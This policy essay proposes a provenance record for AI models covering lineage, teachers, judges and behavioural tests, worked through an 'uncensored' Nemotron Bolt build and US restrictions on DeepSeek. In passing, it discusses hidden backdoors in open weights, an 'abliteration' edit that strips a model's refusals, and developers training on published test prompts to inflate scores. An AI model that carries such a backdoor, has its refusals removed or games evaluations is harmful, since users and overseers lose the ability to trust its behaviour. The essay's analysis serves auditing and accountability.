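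The best argument for such restrictions is about who controls the servers. The Homeland Security order stresses that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the government has wide legal powers to access private companies' systems, and that prompts typed by officials could end up there. No test of a model's behaviour would remove that risk. In a letter reported in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton also warned that open-weight Chinese models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". He has a point, because an auditor who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to find it. A rule based on nationality is also easy for a purchasing officer to apply.

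The Chinese government objects that Washington is using national security as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. There is also a technical objection, which is that an agency running downloaded weights on its own isolated servers sends no prompts to China, so most of the order's concerns about data don't apply. The weights could still contain hidden flaws.

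A publisher's nationality is an even weaker guide to inherited values. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, would write posts critical of China, and the American Bolt didn't behave as its maker's nationality would suggest either. The fingerprints of NVIDIA's Nemotron models also differed depending on whose weights NVIDIA had started from.

American models may also have influenced Chinese ones. In September 2026, three US agencies said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had taken billions of tokens from leading American models for use in distillation. If that is right, some Chinese models were trained on the output of American models, and an American company that builds on one of them may inherit dispositions that originated in the United States.

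Origin rules work reasonably well for hosted services and for judging whether to trust a supplier, but they can't replace tests of behaviour, and they depend on lineage records. The Homeland Security order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That would presumably include Perplexity's R1 1776, which contains DeepSeek's weights. It is less clear whether the order covers a Llama model that a third party trained on R1's answers, and an agency might have no way to tell that it owned one. A vendor that expects to lose a contract over a Chinese base or teacher model also has a reason not to disclose it.

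## What a provenance record should contain

The provenance record proposed below covers a model's base, teachers, judges and tested behaviour together, which none of the main laws or standards calls for. It draws on existing bills of materials and the experiments on inherited dispositions, and no standards body has reviewed it.

| Part | Fields | Why a downstream builder needs them |
|---|---|---|
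| Identity | Name, exact version, file hashes, signer | A test result applies only to the file that someone tested |
| Lineage | Every base, teacher, judge and synthetic-data generator, with its version, channel and training method | These are the models that could have passed on a disposition |
| Evidence | A grade for each link in the lineage | Some links rest on a comparison of weights and others on one person's word |
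| Dispositions | Claim tested, prompts, scoring rules, languages, system prompt, sample size, results for parent and derivative, date, tester | A rate means little without the conditions that produced it |
| Changes | What the builder tried to add or remove, and the retest | Training can weaken a tendency, miss it or make it worse |
| Status | Open notices, a contact, events that trigger an update | People often discover a problem after the release |

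The record also gives its own author and date. The author may be an outsider who knows less than the model's developer.

### Naming the exact file

Models with the same product name can have different lineages. NVIDIA has two models called Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. The one that Ko tested for its answers about Taiwan has 74 billion parameters and descends from NVIDIA's own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The smaller Bolt E4B, which NVIDIA (2026) released on 23 October, descends from Google's Gemma 4 E4B. Someone who looked up the name and found the wrong Bolt would then investigate the wrong company's model.

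A file hash prevents that mistake, but it can also make two nearly identical files look unrelated. The company Unsloth publishes compressed copies of the larger Bolt. According to Unsloth's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3.5 Bolt*, one of them is identical to NVIDIA's 2-bit file except in the embedding layer, which Unsloth stores at lower precision to save half a gigabyte. The two files therefore have different hashes.

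Ko got round this problem by hashing every tensor (a separately stored block of weights) as well as the whole file. When two files share a format, comparing their tensor hashes shows which blocks differ. These hashes take little effort to produce, so a developer with many downstream users should publish them too.

### Lineage and the evidence for it

Each lineage entry lists an upstream model, the channel (weights, text, token probabilities or scores) and the training method. The channel and method are included because both affect how much of a teacher's behaviour a student picks up. For Harvey's legal model Tenet, the main entries would be "Kimi K3; weights; rank-64 LoRA" and "Kimi 2.6; scores; reinforcement learning with expert marking schemes". A model that only rewrote or selected training examples needs an entry too.

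Exact versions are easy to lose. The uncensored Qwen in Ko's study contains 144 tensors that its maker copied from somebody else's uncensored release without recording the revision. Ko could confirm which tensors had changed but not how the new values were computed. A provenance record for this model would have to list the version of the copied release as "unknown".

Each link then receives a grade:

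| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The builder who made the link reports it | Harvey names Kimi K3 as Tenet's base |
| Documented upstream | The link is further up, and the developer who made it has described it publicly | A company that fine-tunes Inkling cites Thinking Machines Lab's technical note on Kimi K2.5 |
| Technically corroborated | Someone has compared weights or outputs, and the result fits the link | A weight fingerprint matches a fine-tune to its base |
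| Unknown | The record's author has no good evidence about the link | Inkling's unnamed teachers |

A link can have two grades at once, such as "declared" and "technically corroborated". The grades describe how strong the evidence for a link is, not how much influence the upstream model had. A link to a base model will often be technically corroborated, but a link to a teacher seldom will, because fingerprints can't reliably identify teachers.

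Some developers will object that a full lineage gives away trade secrets. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency*, a June report on AI bills of materials from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026). The information will therefore often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the fields anyway and have suppliers document each missing item as a "known unknown".

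The record should mark information as "withheld" when the supplier knows it but does not disclose it. Confidentiality is a weaker reason for withholding names than methods. A developer can disclose that Kimi K3 wrote some of its model's training data without publishing the prompts, filters or mixture proportions. If even the name is sensitive, the developer can show it to an auditor in confidence. A judge model's marking scheme may be a real secret, but the public record needs only the judge's name and a general description of what it scored.

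### Four answers instead of a blank

An author who has nothing to put in a field should choose one of these values:

- "None" means that the author has checked. "Teachers: none" is a factual claim.
- "Unknown" means that the author doesn't know.
- "Withheld" means that the author knows and has decided not to publish the answer.
- "Not tested" means that the author knows of no test of this behaviour on this file under these conditions.

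A blank entry could mean several things, and a hurried reader will probably take it to mean that nothing is wrong. Authors may also guess if the record gives them no way to say they don't know. If a hobbyist fine-tunes a model whose page doesn't mention teacher models, they should list that model's teachers as "unknown", though many people would write "none".

A "not tested" entry is useful only if it names the specific disposition that wasn't tested. Nobody can list dispositions they haven't thought of, so builders in each field should agree on a short list that every record covers. The list would include irreversible deletion for an agent that manages files, and political framing in each supported language for a public chatbot.

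The strongest argument against detailed records is that they can give false assurance, because a long, tidy document can look like a certificate. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a bill of materials shows what went into a system but can't fully capture how it behaves at a particular moment. Adding test results gives some evidence of behaviour, but it also makes the document look more authoritative than it should. The record should therefore have no overall score, and it should list untested items beside the results rather than in an appendix.

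Suppliers that fill in the record honestly will also look worse than careless ones. A supplier that writes "unknown" six times may lose a sale to a competitor that wrongly writes "none". Buyers can reduce this problem by asking for the evidence behind each "none" and by making a false entry a breach of contract.

### Recording behaviour and changes

Ko is unusually frank about how much the choice of questions and scoring rules matters, and criticises Ko's own earlier benchmark. That benchmark was adapted from one that searches a model's answers for forbidden phrases, such as claims that Taiwan belongs to China. A model that fails any of the first ten questions scores zero overall.

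Ko applied phrase lists from both benchmarks to the answers in the new study. The lists worked well for the original Qwen, which asserted Beijing's position in 206 of its 211 failed answers. But 64 of the original Bolt's 89 failed answers did not assert that position, and usually reported the claim as Beijing's or denied it. Even "Taiwan is not part of the PRC" failed in Chinese, because it contains a forbidden phrase. Under the older benchmark's rule, both models would have scored zero in every script. A record with only that score would not have shown the large difference between them.

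The name used for the state could also change the result. In Simplified characters, the original Bolt's score was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but calling the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" moved it clearly to Taipei's side (+0.24, with a 95% interval from +0.11 to +0.40). Ko recommends publishing the reference answers, varying the name, and reporting questions of fact separately from questions of opinion, such as whether unification is desirable. Ko judges the facts by the Constitution of the Republic of China. Beijing would reject that standard, but readers who can see it and the individual answers can apply a different one.

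The developer shouldn't have sole control over which values to test, since it could choose only the tests its model passes. Outsiders should be able to add results under their own names and should state any relevant interest. The developer could reply to an unwelcome result but not delete it.

#### Gaming the tests

Readers need the prompts to check a result, but a developer can train on published prompts and improve the model's score without changing much else. A tester should therefore keep some prompts private and write new ones for each retest.

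One of Ko's experiments shows how to do this. Ko tried to move the uncensored Bolt's answers towards Taipei's side by adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. Ko used eight pairs of statements to find the numbers and eight more to choose the strength, following a rule written in advance. The final test used another eight pairs, which Ko had written before trying the method. Scores rose by 0.08 to 0.10 on the pairs used to choose the strength, but only by 0.04 to 0.06 on the new ones. Most of the new pairs started with higher scores, so having less room to rise may explain part of the difference. A record should still give the smaller figures.

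The experiment also shows that a hash of the weights doesn't fully identify what was tested. Ko added the numbers while the model was running, so the weights file and its hash stayed the same. A system prompt also leaves both unchanged. The test conditions therefore have to list everything the tester added at run time.

The "changes" part should include failed attempts. Ko used a similar method to try to close the gap between Bolt's answers in the two Chinese scripts, but it barely narrowed. Knowing that could save another builder several days.

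#### Admissions and lawsuits

A company's lawyers may prefer to record nothing. If an insurer records that its model leaves out the right to appeal in 10.5% of drafts, a customer who lost a claim can use that as evidence. Friedman and Leiserson point out that a difference between a product and its bill of materials can itself be a breach of contract, which they count as an advantage because it makes the requirement easy to enforce. But it also makes every precise entry a risk for the supplier, so "unknown" is the safest answer.

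A company can reduce the legal risk of publishing a record by reporting specific test results, such as "45 of 430 drafts under these conditions", rather than claiming that a model is "safe for insurance letters", which comes close to a promise. Withholding results is also risky, since a court may later see the undisclosed tests. Lawmakers could stop courts from treating the prompt publication of a test result as an admission of fault. But they should not excuse the company from compensating people its product harmed, because companies could then use records to avoid paying.

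### Copying the record at every hop

Each builder should copy the upstream lineage into its own record and link to the original. The copy remains available if the upstream page disappears or its owner restricts access, as with the release that supplied the uncensored Qwen's tensors, and the link lets readers check for newer notices. Each record should list the whole known chain, not only the immediate parent, so that readers can still trace the earlier models if one page is deleted.

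Ordinary page tags are not a substitute for a provenance record. Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, the download page for compressed copies of Bolt, has tags for two NVIDIA dataset collections, a licence and six languages, but none of them shows which models wrote some of Bolt's training data.

The builder should record test results differently from lineage. They should copy the upstream result into the "parent" column and write "not tested" for the new model until someone reruns the test on it.

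If the upstream model has no record, the builder can start one with the model's name and file hash and mark the other fields "unknown". Anyone who later learns more can fill in those fields for every derivative at once.

### A minimum and a fuller record

The full list of fields would be too much for someone who compresses models as a hobby. A minimum record should take a few minutes. This is what the hobbyist who made the insurer's 4-bit file might write:

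```
Model       Claims Helper, 4-bit, version 1.0 (SHA-256 attached)
Made from   Start-up's Claims Helper 1.0 (SHA-256 attached)
Channel     Weights; 4-bit quantisation
Evidence    Declared
Teachers    None in this step
Judges      None in this step
Upstream    Start-up's record, copied below and linked
Behaviour   Not tested
Notices     None known
Contact     hobbyist's account on the download site
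Author      The hobbyist, 2026-11-02
```

The fuller record is for high-stakes uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding insurance claims or running agents that can delete data.

| Part | Minimum | Fuller record |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Name, version, file hash | Hash of each tensor; digital signature |
| Lineage | Every model used in the builder's own step; upstream record copied and linked | Training settings, number of distinct examples, share of data that filters discarded |
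| Evidence | A grade for each link | Independent check of the base; logs of teachers and judges kept for auditors |
| Dispositions | Any results the builder has, or "not tested" | Parent, derivative and an unrelated model, in every language and with every system prompt in use; an outside tester |
| Changes | One sentence | Retest on new prompts, repeated for each compressed copy |
| Status | Notices known to the builder; a contact | Subscription to upstream notices; a deadline for responding |

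The tier should depend on how the model is used, not on the size of the company. Two people selling software that rejects job applicants can do more damage than a large company with an internal search tool. A developer whose model has thousands of derivatives should also keep the fuller record, because everyone who builds on that model can learn what to look for from one good upstream test.

The fuller record is costly, but the tests may be a small part of the cost. Ko's experiments on four models all ran on one desktop computer with a single graphics card, and an AI assistant wrote the code and ran them. Choosing fair questions and checking the answers takes more skill. A vague requirement can also be wasteful. Friedman and Leiserson warn that without agreement on what a bill of materials must contain, some companies will collect too little and others will collect data that hardly helps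 manage risk.

A new version of the file, a notice about an upstream model, or new evidence about the lineage should trigger an update in both tiers. A new language or system prompt should also trigger an update in the fuller record.

### A record for the "uncensored" Bolt

Public documents are enough to fill in much of a record for the uncensored build of Bolt that Ko tested, which a Hugging Face account called BoldingBuilds published. The facts below from NVIDIA's model card and bias statement, and from BoldingBuilds' card, are as Ko reports them. "Unknown" has the meaning given above, so NVIDIA or BoldingBuilds could probably fill in several of the entries marked "Unknown" easily.

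| Identity and status | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-Abliterated-24GB-GGUF |
| Version | Hugging Face revision b6360e7 |
| Hash | SHA-256, listed in Ko's public repository |
| Signer | Unknown |
| Open notices | Unknown |
| Contact | BoldingBuilds' Hugging Face account |
| Record's author | An outsider using public documents, December 2026; neither NVIDIA nor BoldingBuilds has reviewed it |

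"Abliterated" is the usual technical name for this kind of edit, which weakens the pattern of activations behind a model's refusals. The lineage has eight entries:

| Upstream model | Used to make | Channel and method | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB | This file | Weights; edit to remove refusals | Declared; technically corroborated |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 120B-A12B | Bolt | Weights; compression from 120 to 74 billion parameters, with many of the weights then stored at about 2 bits | Documented upstream |
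| Teacher that helped restore accuracy after quantisation; name unknown | Bolt | Distillation; channel unknown | Documented upstream |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Bolt | Text; "Synthetic Identity Data" | Documented upstream |
| Kimi K3 | Bolt | Text; synthetic data aimed at benchmarks | Documented upstream |
| GLM 5.2 | Bolt | Text; agent trajectories aimed at benchmarks | Documented upstream |
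| Teachers of Super VL; names unknown | Super VL | Text, which NVIDIA filtered for political content | Documented upstream |
| Judges | Bolt and Super VL | Unknown | Unknown |

The behavioural results compare the build with its parent. Ko's tests used no system prompt, and Ko switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

| Claim tested | Conditions | Original Bolt | Uncensored build | Tester |
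|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted bias | English only | Tested; results in NVIDIA's documents | Unknown | NVIDIA |
| Sides with Taipei (+1) or Beijing (−1) | 16 pairs of statements; Traditional, Simplified, English | +0.58, +0.05, +0.57 | +0.61, +0.11, +0.62 | Ko, October 2026 |
| Refuses political questions | 27 questions, nine answers each across the three scripts | 1 of 243 | 0 of 243 | Ko, October 2026 |
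| Avoids saying whether it supports Taiwan's independence by naming its maker | Six answers in Chinese, three in English | 4 of 6; 0 of 3 | 4 of 6; 0 of 3 | Ko, October 2026 |
| Helps with harmful requests | None | Unknown | Not tested by Ko | None |

The tester's interest belongs in the record as well: Ko sits in Taiwan's legislature.

Two builders made changes that might have affected these results:

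| Change | What the retest showed |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA used keyword filters to remove politically slanted teacher outputs from Super VL's post-training data | NVIDIA's bias tests of Bolt covered only English; whether the filters covered Chinese is unknown |
| BoldingBuilds edited 100 of the model's 843 tensors to remove refusals | Refusals fell from one to none, too small a change to show whether the edit worked on these questions |

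#### What the entries reveal

The record doesn't explain Bolt's answers about Taiwan, but it narrows down the possible causes. NVIDIA acknowledges in the model card that some teachers' outputs "implicitly align with specific political entities or promote nationalistic narratives". Few developers admit this. Together with the English-only tests, the admission would give a builder with Chinese-speaking customers a good reason to test Bolt in both scripts before using it.

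In the fourth behavioural test, when asked in Chinese about Taiwan's independence, both versions often replied only that they were a language model trained by NVIDIA researchers. They wrote this in Simplified characters even when the question was in Traditional ones. Ko thinks the sentence most likely came from NVIDIA's own post-training data. The lineage includes a dataset about the model's identity that two Qwen models generated. Ko couldn't tell whether the sentence is in that dataset, but NVIDIA could find out with a text search.

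The record should also grade the evidence for each claim separately. Ko's comparison of the tensors strongly supports the link to Bolt, since 743 of them are identical. It doesn't confirm the method, because fine-tuning the same 100 tensors could have produced the same pattern of changes. A builder who saw only "refusals removed" wouldn't know that rounding to 4 bits erased about half of the intended change in 28 of the tensors, according to BoldingBuilds' own card.

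The most serious gap is the last row of behavioural results. People download uncensored builds because they refuse less, but Ko deliberately used no harmful requests. A company considering offering this model to the public would have to test its responses to harmful requests itself, and test any of Unsloth's compressed copies of Bolt separately.

### How other proposals differ

Friedman and Leiserson propose a shorter list for ordinary use. Their draft legislation has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. The model fields cover names, versions, identifiers, hashes, licences, the original developer, the supplier, the lineage and links to other documents. They value lineage partly because it helps people trace "inherited characteristics", but they define it as the models from which a model "was derived", which a developer could reasonably read as including or excluding a teacher. The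 fields have no obvious place for a judge, and test results appear only in linked documents such as model cards.

Friedman and Leiserson keep their list short because they want only information that suppliers can readily get, that directly helps with supply-chain security, and that different companies will record in the same way. They criticise the G7's list because it is voluntary and contains open-ended entries, such as "model input-output properties", which companies could fill in very differently.

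By those standards, the behavioural part of the record proposed here isn't ready to be compulsory. Testers have no agreed vocabulary for dispositions, so two of them might describe the same political slant in incompatible terms. The surrounding fields are easier to standardise, because every tester can give the prompts, languages, sample size, counts and date in the same format, even if the claim itself is free text. A regulator could therefore require identity, lineage and the four explicit answers first, and leave the choice of behavioural tests to contracts until common tests exist.

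Cisco's six categories of supply-chain information come closer in scope because they include both the influence of other models and observed behaviour. However, they are for sorting information and don't specify what a developer must write down.

### Reasons to keep a record

Developers bear the cost of a record, but most of the benefit goes to people downstream. Friedman and Leiserson think that neither a standard nor a legal requirement will fix this mismatch alone. Agreeing on the fields before customers want them may be an academic exercise. But if governments require records before the fields are agreed, suppliers will face a different form from each customer and will probably fight the requirement.

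Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a modest contract term that requires a supplier to know what is in its product and answer questions about it. The payment card industry already requires companies to keep an inventory of the third-party components in their custom software. They acknowledge that such a term relies on the supplier's word, though outside certification and laws against false claims would help. Full records would follow on a published timetable. Their draft gives officials 540 days to settle the minimum fields and another 180 to write them into purchasing rules, or about two years in all.

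Buyers can extend this approach to behaviour without waiting for a standard. An insurer could require its supplier to report one result, such as how often the model and its base model fail to mention the right to appeal, and to say which upstream models the supplier could not identify.

Some developers already have a commercial reason to disclose. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* lists "regulated industries that need to inspect training provenance" among the customers for Nemotron. NVIDIA also sells the chips that run these models, so it gains when other companies build on the models. A company that earns its money by selling access to a secret model has much less to gain from disclosure.

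Restrictions on Chinese models give suppliers a reason to hide where a model came from. A purchasing office can keep these restrictions and still treat a false or evasive entry as worse than an honest but unwelcome one. For example, it could give a supplier that promptly disclosed a problem a chance to replace the model before cancelling the contract.

For hobbyists, convenience will matter more than contracts. Programs that quantise, merge or fine-tune a model already handle its files and settings, so they could write most of a minimum record automatically. Hugging Face could then attach the upstream record when the user uploads the result. The program can't determine which chatbot wrote the examples in a training file, so the user would still have to enter that, or enter "unknown".
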